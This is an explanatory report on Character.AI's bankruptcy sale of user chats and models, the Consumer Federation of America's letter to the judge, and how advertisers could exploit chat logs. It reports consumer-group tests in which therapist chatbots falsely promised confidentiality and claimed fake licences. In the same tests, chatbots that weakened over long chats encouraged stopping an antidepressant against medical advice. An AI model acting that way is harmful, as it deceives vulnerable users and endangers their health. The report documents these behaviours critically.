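# The Consumer Federation of America's warning about Character.AI chats and the deletion of models trained on them

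## Character.AI, its bankruptcy and the sale of its users' chats

Character.AI is a website and app on which people talk with chatbots that play characters. The company behind it, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and is selling its business, including its logs of users' conversations. In November the Consumer Federation of America, a US nonprofit association of consumer groups, warned the bankruptcy judge in a letter that other companies could abuse those conversations. It also cited precedent for demanding the deletion of AI models built on improperly obtained data.

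### The platform and its chat logs

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for other people to talk to, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. These conversations usually have no task to finish, so a role-play or an imaginary friendship can go on indefinitely. The research firm Sacra puts average use in early 2024 at 75 minutes a day. Users talk with characters for weeks or months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, and the company stores every exchange on its servers. The service needs these records because returning users expect to resume a story where it broke off.

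Some Character.AI characters posed as therapists or physicians, and users raised self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The Attorney General also reports that characters drew adults and children into explicit sexual conversations. He opposes the sale, but his account fits Harrison Dupré's reporting in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) on young users who treated characters as friends, therapists and romantic partners. The logs are not anonymous, since each chat links to the user's profile and to technical data such as the IP address, which identifies an internet connection. The company also gave risk scores to users it had flagged.

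One of the young users was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024, after a breakdown that Harrison Dupré ties closely to his relationship with a character. His family sued, and in 2026 the company settled multiple lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among teenagers. By then it had changed its rules for minors. Fortune (2025) reported that it had committed to bar under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November 2025, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce a new system for checking ages. Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026, becoming the first state to bring a chatbot harm case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

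### How many users

The attorneys general who oppose the sale count more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Press coverage more often cites 20 million monthly users. The similarity is a coincidence. People can abandon accounts or open several, so the account total shows how many sets of records exist but is a poor guide to how many people still log in. The monthly figure counts only people who used the app that month, and it presumably includes people outside the United States.

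The monthly figure is also out of date. Sacra dates it to early 2024 and PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* to February 2025, while the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) used "over 20 million" in the January 2026 complaint. A young app's audience is unlikely to stay the same size for two years, so people probably kept repeating an early number. The company has since shut teenagers out of its main feature and lost most of its staff, so the audience at the time of the sale may well have been smaller. The total number of accounts matters more for privacy, because the logs of someone who quit in 2024 can be sold along with everyone else's.

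The count of minors' accounts, about a tenth of the total, is probably too low because it is based on registered ages. A 13-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth would be counted as an adult unless the company's later age checks detected the false date.

### Why the company failed

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media reported from a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The company spent $13.8 million a month in 2024 on compute, the processing power that runs its models, and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, which would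 not have covered the compute bill alone. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Adams said that the company cut costs in part by no longer developing its own foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which a chatbot runs). Instead, it further trained open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to download. At least some of the AI models in the sale therefore probably began as other developers' work.

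The company's explanation to users, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), was "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reads the court papers as showing that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them, and the compute figures support his reading. The company owed more than $50 million when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

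### How a bankruptcy sale works

A US company that cannot pay its debts can ask for protection under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. Creditors must then stop trying to collect, and the company keeps operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. Character.AI chose to sell its assets, and it kept its site running and continued to bill subscribers.

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code covers sales outside a company's ordinary business. Character.AI sells $9.99 monthly subscriptions as part of its ordinary business, but to sell the whole app it has to notify everyone with a stake and win the judge's approval at a hearing. Buyers like these sales because they get the assets "free and clear," meaning lenders and other claimants must seek payment from the sale money and the buyer doesn't take on most of the seller's old debts. Buyers also like the speed, since many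 section 363 sales go through in the first 60 to 90 days of a case. Character.AI plans to close its sale 80 days after filing.

Before the auction, the seller usually signs a provisional deal with one bidder, called the stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price. The stalking horse examines the business and negotiates a contract, and rivals can then use that work to outbid it. To make the risk worth taking, the seller often promises it a break-up fee if someone else wins. For the Character.AI platform, the proposed fee was $350,000, or 3.5% of the opening bid.

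### Two deals

The first bidder was Disney, which had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in 2025 over the unauthorised use of its characters. But by 18 September 2026, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy, the two companies had signed an agreement on transition services, according to the court notice reproduced in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). They signed a stalking horse agreement on 13 October. For $20 million, Disney would get a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to certain intellectual property, so both Disney and whoever buys the platform can use the technology indefinitely. The licence excludes the platform and the chat histories, according to Stenlund's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (2026), which cites Reuters. Disney had already hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees. State attorneys general objected that the process favoured Disney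 over other potential buyers, but Judge Brendan L. Shannon let it proceed and approved the bidding rules on 4 November.

Character.AI still needed a buyer for everything Disney did not want, including the chat logs. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose it as the stalking horse bidder for the consumer platform, at a price of $10 million in cash plus assumed liabilities, which are the seller's debts and obligations that the buyer takes on (Faisal, 2026, *42 States Move to Block Character.AI*). The sale also included the AI models, the app and Character.AI's advertising network accounts (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November and owed a $1 million deposit two days later (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further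 consent*).

Character.AI tried to keep the identity of the bidder's backer secret. On 23 November a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection to the deal. That same week Judge Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on condition that the company disclose the backer, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Two other objectors then withdrew their objections, which had concerned the choice of lead bidder. They were the US Trustee (the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog) and the consumer privacy ombudsman (an independent adviser to the court on how the sale would affect privacy). Their withdrawal did not mean they endorsed the sale itself, which the judge had yet to consider.

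The company had set the auction for 1 December and announced the outcome a day later, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, and Immersive Holdings LLC was the backup bidder. Disney won its licence at the original price of $20 million.

Reports give the winning price as either $24.7 million or more than $32 million. Both are correct, because the smaller figure is the cash and the larger adds non-cash consideration, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The non-cash part was therefore valued at more than $7 million, but the company's announcement gives no breakdown. It probably consists of assumed liabilities, since the opening bid included some, and the buyer is also taking over 58 server and AI infrastructure contracts.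 The cash figure is the better comparison with the $10 million opening bid, and is about two and a half times as large. Together with Disney's $20 million, the cash comes to $44.7 million, which is less than the company's debts at the filing even before the costs of the bankruptcy.

### Who wants what

Character.AI wants the court to approve both deals. Disney wants the technology and the people who built it. Character.AI says Smirks and Pangs wants to keep running the platform. The creditors want to be paid, so they benefit from a higher price (the company's list of creditors and other parties to notify has more than 200 names). The US Trustee wants a process that follows the rules, which here meant a bidder with a known owner. The attorneys general asked the judge to reject the November terms, keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale, and attach conditions that protect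 users. On the eve of the auction, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10 million deal still put no privacy limits on the buyer.

The company now says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any data associated with them, to Smirks and Pangs. Some reports after the auction still counted two million minors' accounts in the transfer, but that figure comes from the earlier terms. This is a real concession, but it can protect only the children the company knows are under 18.

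It also rejects the description of the deal as a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. That is plausible, since a companion app would be worth much less to its users without their past conversations. But the attorneys general noted that the November contract required the buyer to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, and most of the others had gone to Disney. Octave will have to find people to run the service, and what it does with the chat logs in the long run will depend more on the terms the court attaches than on its stated purpose.

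The court has not yet ruled on either deal. Judge Shannon's hearing was moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, so Faisal (2026) was premature in writing on 6 December, in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, that the platform "has a new owner". If the judge approves, the company expects to close both deals on or about 31 December. If the Smirks and Pangs deal fails to close, Immersive Holdings is entitled to buy the platform instead. In October the company told users that it would shut the service down if no one bid to keep it running.

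## What the Consumer Federation's letter says and asks

Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation's director of AI and privacy, wrote to Judge Shannon on 12 November 2026. He said he was writing to draw the court's attention to the "intense sensitivity" of Character.AI's data and to the dangers of a sale. The company named Smirks and Pangs as its opening bidder two days later, so Winters was warning about a sale of the chat logs to any buyer. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the four-page letter at length.

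### What users tell a chatbot

Winters wrote that chat logs may include users' relationship problems, family life, mental and physical health, politics, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, money worries and conflicts at work. The company also holds any voice recordings, photos and video that users uploaded. These are harder to anonymise than text because a voice or face can identify someone even after the company removes the name from the account.

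The claim is easy to accept because "may include" is cautious, but how often users disclose such things is harder to say. Some evidence comes from ChatGPT, a different product. The Washington Post analysed tens of thousands of public ChatGPT conversations and found that emotional ones were common and that people often shared highly personal details. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report that Winters enclosed with his letter, cites that analysis. Character.AI's users probably disclose at least as much, since many of its characters are made for users to confide in.

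Winters attributes this to free-form, long-running conversations in which people talk in an "unguarded manner". A chatbot asks follow-up questions, whereas a social media profile has fixed fields and most people think about who will see it. In the tests described below, a character playing a psychiatrist asked, "When was the last time you missed a day of Prozac?" A real user's answer would have left a record in the log of how reliably they took an antidepressant. The app's design may also encourage people to open up. Hengesbach and Winters point out that it looks like an ordinary messaging app, shows no timestamps and sends emails that prompt people to come back.

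Winters said people were also candid because the chatbots told them their chats were private. He quoted three replies from the federation's testing, including "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

### The buyers and the models

Winters feared abuse "especially by data brokers, advertising tech companies, and surveillance contractors". Data brokers collect and sell personal data, ad tech companies use it to target advertisements, and surveillance contractors supply monitoring tools and data, often to governments. Disney, whose licence excludes the chats, was the only bidder the company had publicly named by then. So the warning is best read as about what an owner could do with the logs, including reselling them. It applies as much to an investment firm as to a data broker if the contract doesn't limit what the firm does.

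The letter's other main claim is that users' chats are built into the AI models. Winters wrote that "there is precedent for demanding algorithmic disgorgement", or model deletion. If the models do contain users' chats, keeping the chat logs out of the sale would solve only part of the problem, because the buyer is getting the models as well. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), an opinion piece, supports Winters's basic point by reporting that Character.AI acknowledges in its own documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions. How much of any one conversation survives in the model weights is a separate, technical question.

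The remark about precedent means only that regulators have demanded deletion in other cases. It doesn't follow that a bankruptcy judge should order deletion in this case, and Winters did not write that one should.

### What Winters asked the judge to do

Rijo reports that Winters cited no section of the Bankruptcy Code and sought no particular order. He was the only signatory, and no lawyer's name appears on the letter. He closed by offering to "remain available to discuss if we can be helpful". The court clerk received the letter on 13 November and entered it on the public docket three days later, as No. 176 in case 26-11603. The docket lists it as a "response", but it is not a formal objection to the sale.

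When someone with a stake in the case objects to a sale, the judge normally has to deal with the objection before approving the sale. The letter contains no request, so Judge Shannon has nothing to grant or refuse. He can consider Winters's points, but he can also approve the sale without mentioning them.

The state attorneys general did formally ask the judge to exclude both the sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, in an objection that Jones dates to 20 November. They cited past deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. Their request falls short of deletion, because a model excluded from the sale would stay with the bankrupt company until someone decided what to do with it.

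The federation does not appear to have called for deletion more directly anywhere else. Winters described the situation to Bloomberg Law as "one of the, if not the biggest nightmare scenario", but did not name a remedy in that remark. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that has worked with the federation on chatbots, repeated the remark in its *AI Weekly* item of 25 November.

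The federation's earlier proposals, made when it published the chatbot tests in January, were for regulators to enforce existing consumer protection and privacy law and for states to pass a model chatbot bill that it supports (Consumer Federation of America, *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots*, 2026). The group seems to have gone no further in public than the sentence about precedent.

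### The January 2026 chatbot tests

Winters enclosed two documents as evidence. The more recent is *No license required*, which he wrote with Ellen Hengesbach of U.S. PIRG Education Fund, another consumer advocacy group. They chose five of the most-used generic mental health characters on Character.AI, four therapists and a psychiatrist. One researcher held a single continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character. The researcher always played the same fictional adult, who had anxiety and depression, took antidepressants, and was unhappy with both the medication and their psychiatrist.

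When the researcher asked, all five characters falsely replied that the conversation was confidential. Character.AI states in its policies that it collects users' chats and may share user data with third parties. Hengesbach and Winters also note that the confidentiality rules for therapy do not cover chatbots.

In the letter, Winters put this finding a little more strongly than the tests support. He wrote that during "extensive testing" the chatbots had "encouraged users to share personal sensitive information" by assuring them of privacy, but the report describes characters that claimed confidentiality when asked. A false answer misleads only the people who ask, whereas an unprompted assurance would mislead everyone who talked to the character. The people who ask may well have the most sensitive things to say, though, so the harm to each could be greater. Five conversations held by one researcher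 are also not extensive testing, even with the handful that the federation had run for its 2025 complaint.

The other main finding was that safeguards weakened as conversations went on. In message 48 of the chat with the character that the report calls Therapist 1, the fictional user first suggested stopping the medication. The chatbot asked about side effects and whether the user had talked to a doctor. Fifteen messages later it praised the user's "bravery" for wanting to stop. At message 68 it recommended tapering slowly under a doctor's guidance, but at message 97 it gave its own schedule of dose cuts. When the user mentioned that the psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, the chatbot replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." By about message 120 it was advising the user to trust their instincts.

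The psychiatrist character resisted for longer. At around message 92 it was still advising the user to talk to their real psychiatrist, but about 57 messages later it congratulated the user on deciding to come off the drug and offered to work out how. The other three characters did not go as far as giving a taper plan.

Hengesbach and Winters say this was not a comprehensive review. A chatbot generates a new reply each time, so a second conversation with the same character could have gone differently, and the researcher kept returning to the idea of stopping medication. Two characters out of five is also far too few to estimate how often safeguards fail. The general pattern is still credible because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

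The confidentiality result is stronger, since all five characters gave the same false answer. If fewer than about 55% of therapist characters gave that answer, five chosen at random would all give it less than 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The researchers picked popular characters instead of a random sample, but popular characters matter most here because more people have confided in them.

The finding about safeguards mainly concerns safety, but it also shows what a chat log can contain. A real person who had the Therapist 1 conversation would have left a record of their diagnosis, their drug and its dose, and their decision to stop taking the drug against a psychiatrist's advice. Character.AI could transfer that record to a buyer of its platform.

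### The June 2025 complaint

The second enclosure is the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint that the federation and 21 other organisations signed. They sent it on 10 June 2025 to the FTC and, in every state and the District of Columbia, to the attorney general and the boards that license mental health professionals. It accuses both Character.AI and Meta, whose AI Studio also lets people create characters, of facilitating the unlicensed practice of medicine and deceiving users. The groups made four claims:

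- Chatbots falsely claimed to have professional licences and experience.
- Chatbots falsely claimed that conversations were confidential.
- The companies broke their own terms of use, which prohibit medical advice, by allowing and promoting these characters.
- The warnings to users were inadequate.

The groups tested Character.AI's most popular therapist character, which had over 46 million interactions. When asked about confidentiality, it replied that everything was confidential unless a subpoena or other legal process required disclosure. But the company's privacy policy allowed it to use chats for training models, developing new products and marketing. Character.AI displayed a notice that the character was "not a real person or licensed professional", but only during the first few messages and in smaller type than the character's description of itself as a licensed therapist. The notice,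 as quoted in the complaint, contradicts the character's claim to hold a licence but doesn't mention privacy.

In another test, the groups created a "Trauma therapist" character and specified in its description that it was unlicensed. It still claimed to be licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number, which the groups checked and found belonged to nobody. Since the description said the opposite, the false claim must have come from Character.AI's model rather than the character's creator.

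This matters because of Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Character.AI could argue that its users write the characters. The groups reply that creators control only the opening greeting and a short description, and that the company's model generates the rest. The trauma therapist test supports them. For the character with 46 million interactions, the claim about licences appeared in the opening message, which a creator may have written, but the promise of confidentiality came in answer to a question.

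The groups asked for investigations and enforcement but did not ask for any model to be deleted. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI over much the same issue, a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. Winters welcomed the suit in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* (2026). The groups' complaint may have helped prompt the suit, but journalists had been reporting on fake chatbot licences since at least April 2025, so Pennsylvania could have sued without it. Kentucky's January 2026 suit is less closely related because it centres on harm to children. It came a month after 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for better safeguards against sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies, according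 to Bloomberg Government.

Character.AI took some steps to protect users after the complaint, but therapist characters stayed up. Hengesbach and Winters found them easily seven months later, although the company's rules still prohibited them. In the company's December announcement of the auction result, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, its chief executive said the new owner was committed to keeping the community safe. His statement did not mention what the chatbots had told people about privacy.

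### Does a false promise mean the data was improperly obtained?

The case for deleting a model usually starts with showing that the company got or used the data wrongfully. Otherwise, Character.AI can say that people typed their secrets into its app voluntarily, under a privacy policy that told them what would happen. The characters' false promises of privacy are a reply to this argument. For example, a user might ask a therapist character whether their chat is private, be told that it is, and then describe an eating disorder. The company would then have that information because its product gave a false answer.

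US consumer protection law is fairly favourable to this argument. A statement can be deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable person about something that affects their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that each user believed the statement. Confidentiality matters to somebody deciding what to tell a therapist. A correction buried in a privacy policy does not usually excuse a false statement made up front.

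Character.AI's best defence is probably that the promise was part of the fiction, and that a reasonable person who has seen a notice that the character isn't real won't trust what it says about data handling. That argument would be convincing for an obviously fictional character, such as a pirate, but it is weaker for one that presents itself as a licensed therapist on a service where people go for emotional support.

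Even if the defence fails, much remains to be proven. The person in the January tests was fictional, so the tests show what the chatbots would say but not how many real users asked about privacy or what they then disclosed. The argument also covers only some of the logs. Someone who spent a year on a fantasy role-play and never asked was not deceived in this way, and destroying a whole model looks more drastic when a smaller share of its data is affected.

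It may be possible to establish which chats went into which model. According to the states' filings, as Jones describes them, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where the transferred training data for each model came from and which consents and policies applied. A regulator or the court could ask to see those records.

A claim could also rest on Character.AI's own promises, not just those of its chatbots. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that, according to the attorneys general, the company promised users it would never sell their data. This seems to conflict with the federation's 2025 complaint, which says the policies of Character.AI and Meta allow them to sell user data to other companies. The attorneys general and the federation may be relying on different documents, or on versions from different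 dates. If the attorneys general are right, a claim would not depend on whether a company is bound by what its chatbot says. But a promise not to sell data is a better argument against transferring the logs than for deleting models that the company has already trained.

The case for deletion may be stronger for children's data. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI failed to get verifiable parental consent for users under 13, then used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. Federal law generally requires such consent before a company collects a young child's data. If Kentucky can prove its allegation, the case would not depend on whether a chatbot had promised those children anything.

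## How advertising firms and data brokers could use the chats

Winters named the kinds of company that might abuse the chat logs, but he did not explain how in the passages quoted from his letter. The companies would mostly use ordinary advertising technology. Advertising companies track what people do on websites and apps, infer their interests and show them the ads they are most likely to act on, as Batt (2026) explains in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*. Chat logs suit this purpose because they leave less to infer. Someone who tells a chatbot they are two months behind on a credit card has stated what an advertiser would otherwise have to guess from their browsing.

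An owner of the chat logs could sell the text, keep it and use what it reveals to target ads on Character.AI, or run the platform for a few years and then sell the data. These risks are not equally likely, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

### From a conversation to an audience

Dana is a hypothetical Character.AI user, a 34-year-old hospital pharmacist in Toledo, Ohio. There is no evidence that Character.AI or its buyer has treated anyone's data in the way this example describes. Over a year, Dana talks to a therapist character about her depression, the antidepressant she keeps forgetting to take and her $9,000 of credit card debt. She also talks about her attraction to women, which she has not mentioned to her family.

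The owner must link the conversation to a person or a device before using any of this for advertising. Character.AI has Dana's email address and date of birth from her account. It also collects user, chat and session IDs, IP addresses and advertising IDs, according to Terms.Law (2026), which reviews companies' privacy policies. An advertising ID is a number that a phone gives to apps so that advertisers can recognise the same phone across them. iPhone users must give permission before an app can use it to track them, and Android users can delete it, so the email address is often a more dependable link.

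Next, the owner has to turn a year of rambling conversation into traits an advertiser can use. Staff could not read millions of logs, but a language model could process each one and list the user's likely illnesses, debts and sexual orientation. If Dana's log were 100,000 words long, it would contain about 130,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At $0.10 per million tokens, processing it with a small model would cost just over a cent. Even if Dana never stated her orientation, the model could guess it from the characters she flirts with.

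Some guesses would be wrong, especially on Character.AI, where so much of the text is fiction. If Dana also plays a widow in a Victorian melodrama, a model might wrongly record her as widowed. But advertisers can tolerate many errors. Suppose that 8% of adults have depression, and that 60% of the people a model labels as depressed actually have it. Someone in the labelled group would be 7.5 times as likely to have depression as an adult chosen at random. The other 40% of the group would have a false health label that they might never discover.

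The owner can now place Dana in segments, which are lists of people who share a trait, such as "takes antidepressants" or "behind on credit cards". A segment needs only identifiers, such as email addresses, so a company could sell a list that reveals what people said without sharing any of their conversations. A ban on selling chats would prevent this only if it also covered information derived from them.

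The owner finds Dana outside Character.AI by matching its list against another company's records. Companies often do this by hashing email addresses, which turns each address into a string of characters. The same address always produces the same string, so two companies can find their shared customers without exchanging readable addresses. A data broker might already have Dana's full name, home address and estimated income. After the match, it could add depression and debt to its file on her.

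Dana might then see ads for debt settlement or an online pharmacy in apps unrelated to Character.AI. Batt gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about an eating disorder and later sees ads for treatment programmes or weight-loss products. The treatment ads could help that person, but the weight-loss ads could worsen the disorder.

Scammers could use the same targeting. Tech Justice Law, where Batt works, and the Consumer Federation are suing Meta for allegedly directing scam ads to the users most vulnerable to them, such as people who have clicked on scams before. A broker could also license Dana's segment to many customers. She would have no dealings with them, so she would struggle to find out who had the information or ask them to delete it.

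### Why removing names would not hide Dana

If the owner deletes Dana's name before selling anything, her email address and advertising ID still identify her. Hashing the address does not prevent this, because companies use hashed addresses to match people. If the owner removes those identifiers too, her date of birth, sex and ZIP code may be enough to identify her. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that this combination was unique for 87% of Americans.

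The text would remain a problem even if the owner removed all of these. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. New York Times reporters soon identified one of them, Thelma Arnold of Georgia, from her searches. A year of Dana's conversations would probably reveal more than a list of searches. Software can blank out names and addresses, but a phrase like "the only pharmacist on nights this month" contains neither and would identify her to anyone at the hospital.

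Thorough anonymisation would also defeat the stated purpose of the transfer, because whoever runs Character.AI has to keep each log linked to an account.

Google bought data from the bankrupt Spirit Airlines for $10 million. The purchase included 500 million workplace chats and collaboration records and 100 million emails, according to AdExchanger's *Demand For Dead Data; ChatGPT’s Miraculous, Disappearing Advertisers*, which cites Bloomberg Law. Spirit supplied de-identified data and left out passenger details that advertisers could use to reach people. The deal shows that a bankrupt company's stored conversations can attract a large buyer, though these were employees' work messages, and Google did not need to keep anyone's account running.

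### Character.AI's advertising business

Character.AI already makes money from ads. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) takes its figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration. The company began showing ads in its app in mid-2025 through several ad networks, which place ads in apps for many advertisers. Monthly ad revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when subscriptions brought in $2.8 million. In March 2026 it also amended a revenue-sharing deal with a leading ad provider.

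According to the declaration, the service has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, well below the 20 million often cited in press reports. Users spend an average of about two hours a day on it. With 12 million users, ads earned the company roughly 21 cents per user per month. At $9.99 each, $2.8 million in subscriptions implies about 280,000 subscribers, or a little over 2% of users. This estimate is rough because it ignores discounts and app-store fees, but ads are clearly the main way to earn money from nearly everyone else.

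A new owner will therefore have a strong incentive to earn more from ads. The company would have had to more than quadruple its ad revenue to cover its August losses through ads alone. The losses may be smaller now that most of the staff have gone to Disney. Still, better targeting usually lets a company charge more for the same ad space, and the chats are probably the most revealing data Character.AI has.

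Former users are a separate concern because the owner can't show them in-app ads. Apart from training models on their chats, it could profit from the chats only by tempting these users back or using the data elsewhere. Rijo reports that Character.AI has about 163 million current and past users, according to a motion in the bankruptcy case, so most people who have used it no longer do so in a typical month.

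The assets for sale include what a buyer would need to continue the advertising business. Rijo reports that the schedule filed in November lists advertising and analytics data and the accounts through which Character.AI earns money from third-party ads. The buyer would also get records of which users had opted out of advertising uses of their data. Most of this is normal when an app with ads is sold, and the opt-out records help protect users because the buyer needs them to respect earlier choices. But the buyer would have the conversations, identifiers and ad-network accounts together, so it could put Dana in a segment without getting anything from a broker.

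Ordinary in-app advertising does not require chat text. The app typically sends an ad network a request with the phone's advertising ID, IP address and approximate location, and the network chooses an ad. It is unclear whether Character.AI has ever used what people wrote to choose the ads they saw.

### What the privacy policy permits

Character.AI's privacy policy appears to allow advertising firms and data brokers to use the chats. According to Terms.Law's summary of the version effective from 1 July 2026, the company may draw inferences about users and tailor advertising to them. It may share data with advertising and analytics providers, and with a company that acquires it. It also collects data on how people interact with ads on platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. Depending on where they live, users may be able to opt out of targeted advertising or the sale of their data.

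Terms.Law's assessment is automated, so its details may be unreliable. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, also used a model to summarise the policy and reached a similar conclusion. But it withdrew the clauses it had quoted because they did not appear in any copy of the policy it held. Because the two summaries agree, there is reasonable evidence that the policy allows tailored ads, but they do not establish whether the data that Character.AI shares with outside advertising companies includes chat text.

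In its policy, Character.AI also asks users not to submit sensitive personal information, which is hard to reconcile with hosting therapist characters.

Constantin reports that, according to the attorneys general, Character.AI promised never to sell users' data, but even that promise might not rule out advertising uses. Most people would take selling data to mean handing it over for money. California law also counts exchanges for other things of value as sales, which can include some of the data sharing behind targeted ads. Character.AI could therefore have kept its promise in the everyday sense while selling data under California law.

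### Evidence of markets in sensitive data and AI chats

Data brokers sell information about people's mental health. Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, contacted 37 brokers for a 2023 study, and 11 were willing to sell her the data she asked for, which covered conditions such as depression and anxiety. Prices ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $100,000 a year. The study shows there is a market for segments like Dana's, though it did not involve chatbot logs.

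Two FTC cases from 2023 show how companies match sensitive information to advertising accounts. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online therapy company, had promised to keep health data private but gave email addresses, IP addresses and answers from a health questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp had hashed the email addresses, but Facebook could still match them to its users. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

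In the other case, the FTC alleged that GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had uploaded to Facebook lists of people who bought particular medicines, to show them health ads. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and neither case concerned chat logs. BetterHelp and GoodRx were trying to promote their own services, so sensitive data can reach advertising companies even when nobody intends to sell it.

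Companies can also pass data to brokers through marketing partnerships. In 2024, the food delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $375,000 over California's claims that it had disclosed customer information through such partnerships, including to a data broker, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The information did not include conversations.

The closest evidence for the Consumer Federation's warning comes from a browser extension. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users, had been collecting people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots since July. The publisher's privacy policy described sharing data with an affiliated data broker, BiScience. Data companies evidently see some value in the text of AI chats, but the extension copied the conversations from users' browsers rather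 than getting them from the chatbot companies.

A 2026 lawsuit alleged that Perplexity, an AI search company, had disclosed complete chat transcripts to Meta and Google through tracking tools, along with email and IP addresses, even in "Incognito" mode. The plaintiff dropped the case, Batt reports, so no court tested the allegations. They describe a plausible way for chats to reach advertising companies but are weak evidence that Perplexity shared them.

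Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could use people's interactions with its AI services to target ads across its social media platforms, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*. Because Meta runs both the chatbot and the advertising system, it can profit from the conversations without selling them.

CrushOn, a companion chatbot app, resembles Character.AI more closely. The Mozilla Foundation found that CrushOn's privacy policy lists chats as a source of health information and allows commercial uses, including advertising. But a company might use chats less broadly than its privacy policy allows.

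US government agencies buy commercial data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to buy it. In a report the government released in 2023, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence described extensive purchases of commercial data and warned that the data could be highly sensitive. Neither disclosure concerned chatbot logs, but both show that an agency might be able to buy information it would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. That would be a serious concern if chats came onto the market.

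Companies have therefore carried out each step in Dana's example, usually with other kinds of data. None of these cases shows a companion chatbot company supplying its chat logs to a data broker, so the warning is about a plausible risk rather than an established practice.

### The company's reply

Character.AI replied on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will run the platform. The company added that the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

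This is a fairly good answer to the fear that the buyer will sell the raw logs. No evidence found so far shows that the buyer plans to sell chats to brokers. Selling them would also put at risk a platform that cost more than $32 million, since many users would leave if they learned their conversations were for sale. A sale would make more sense for an owner that had given up on the app.

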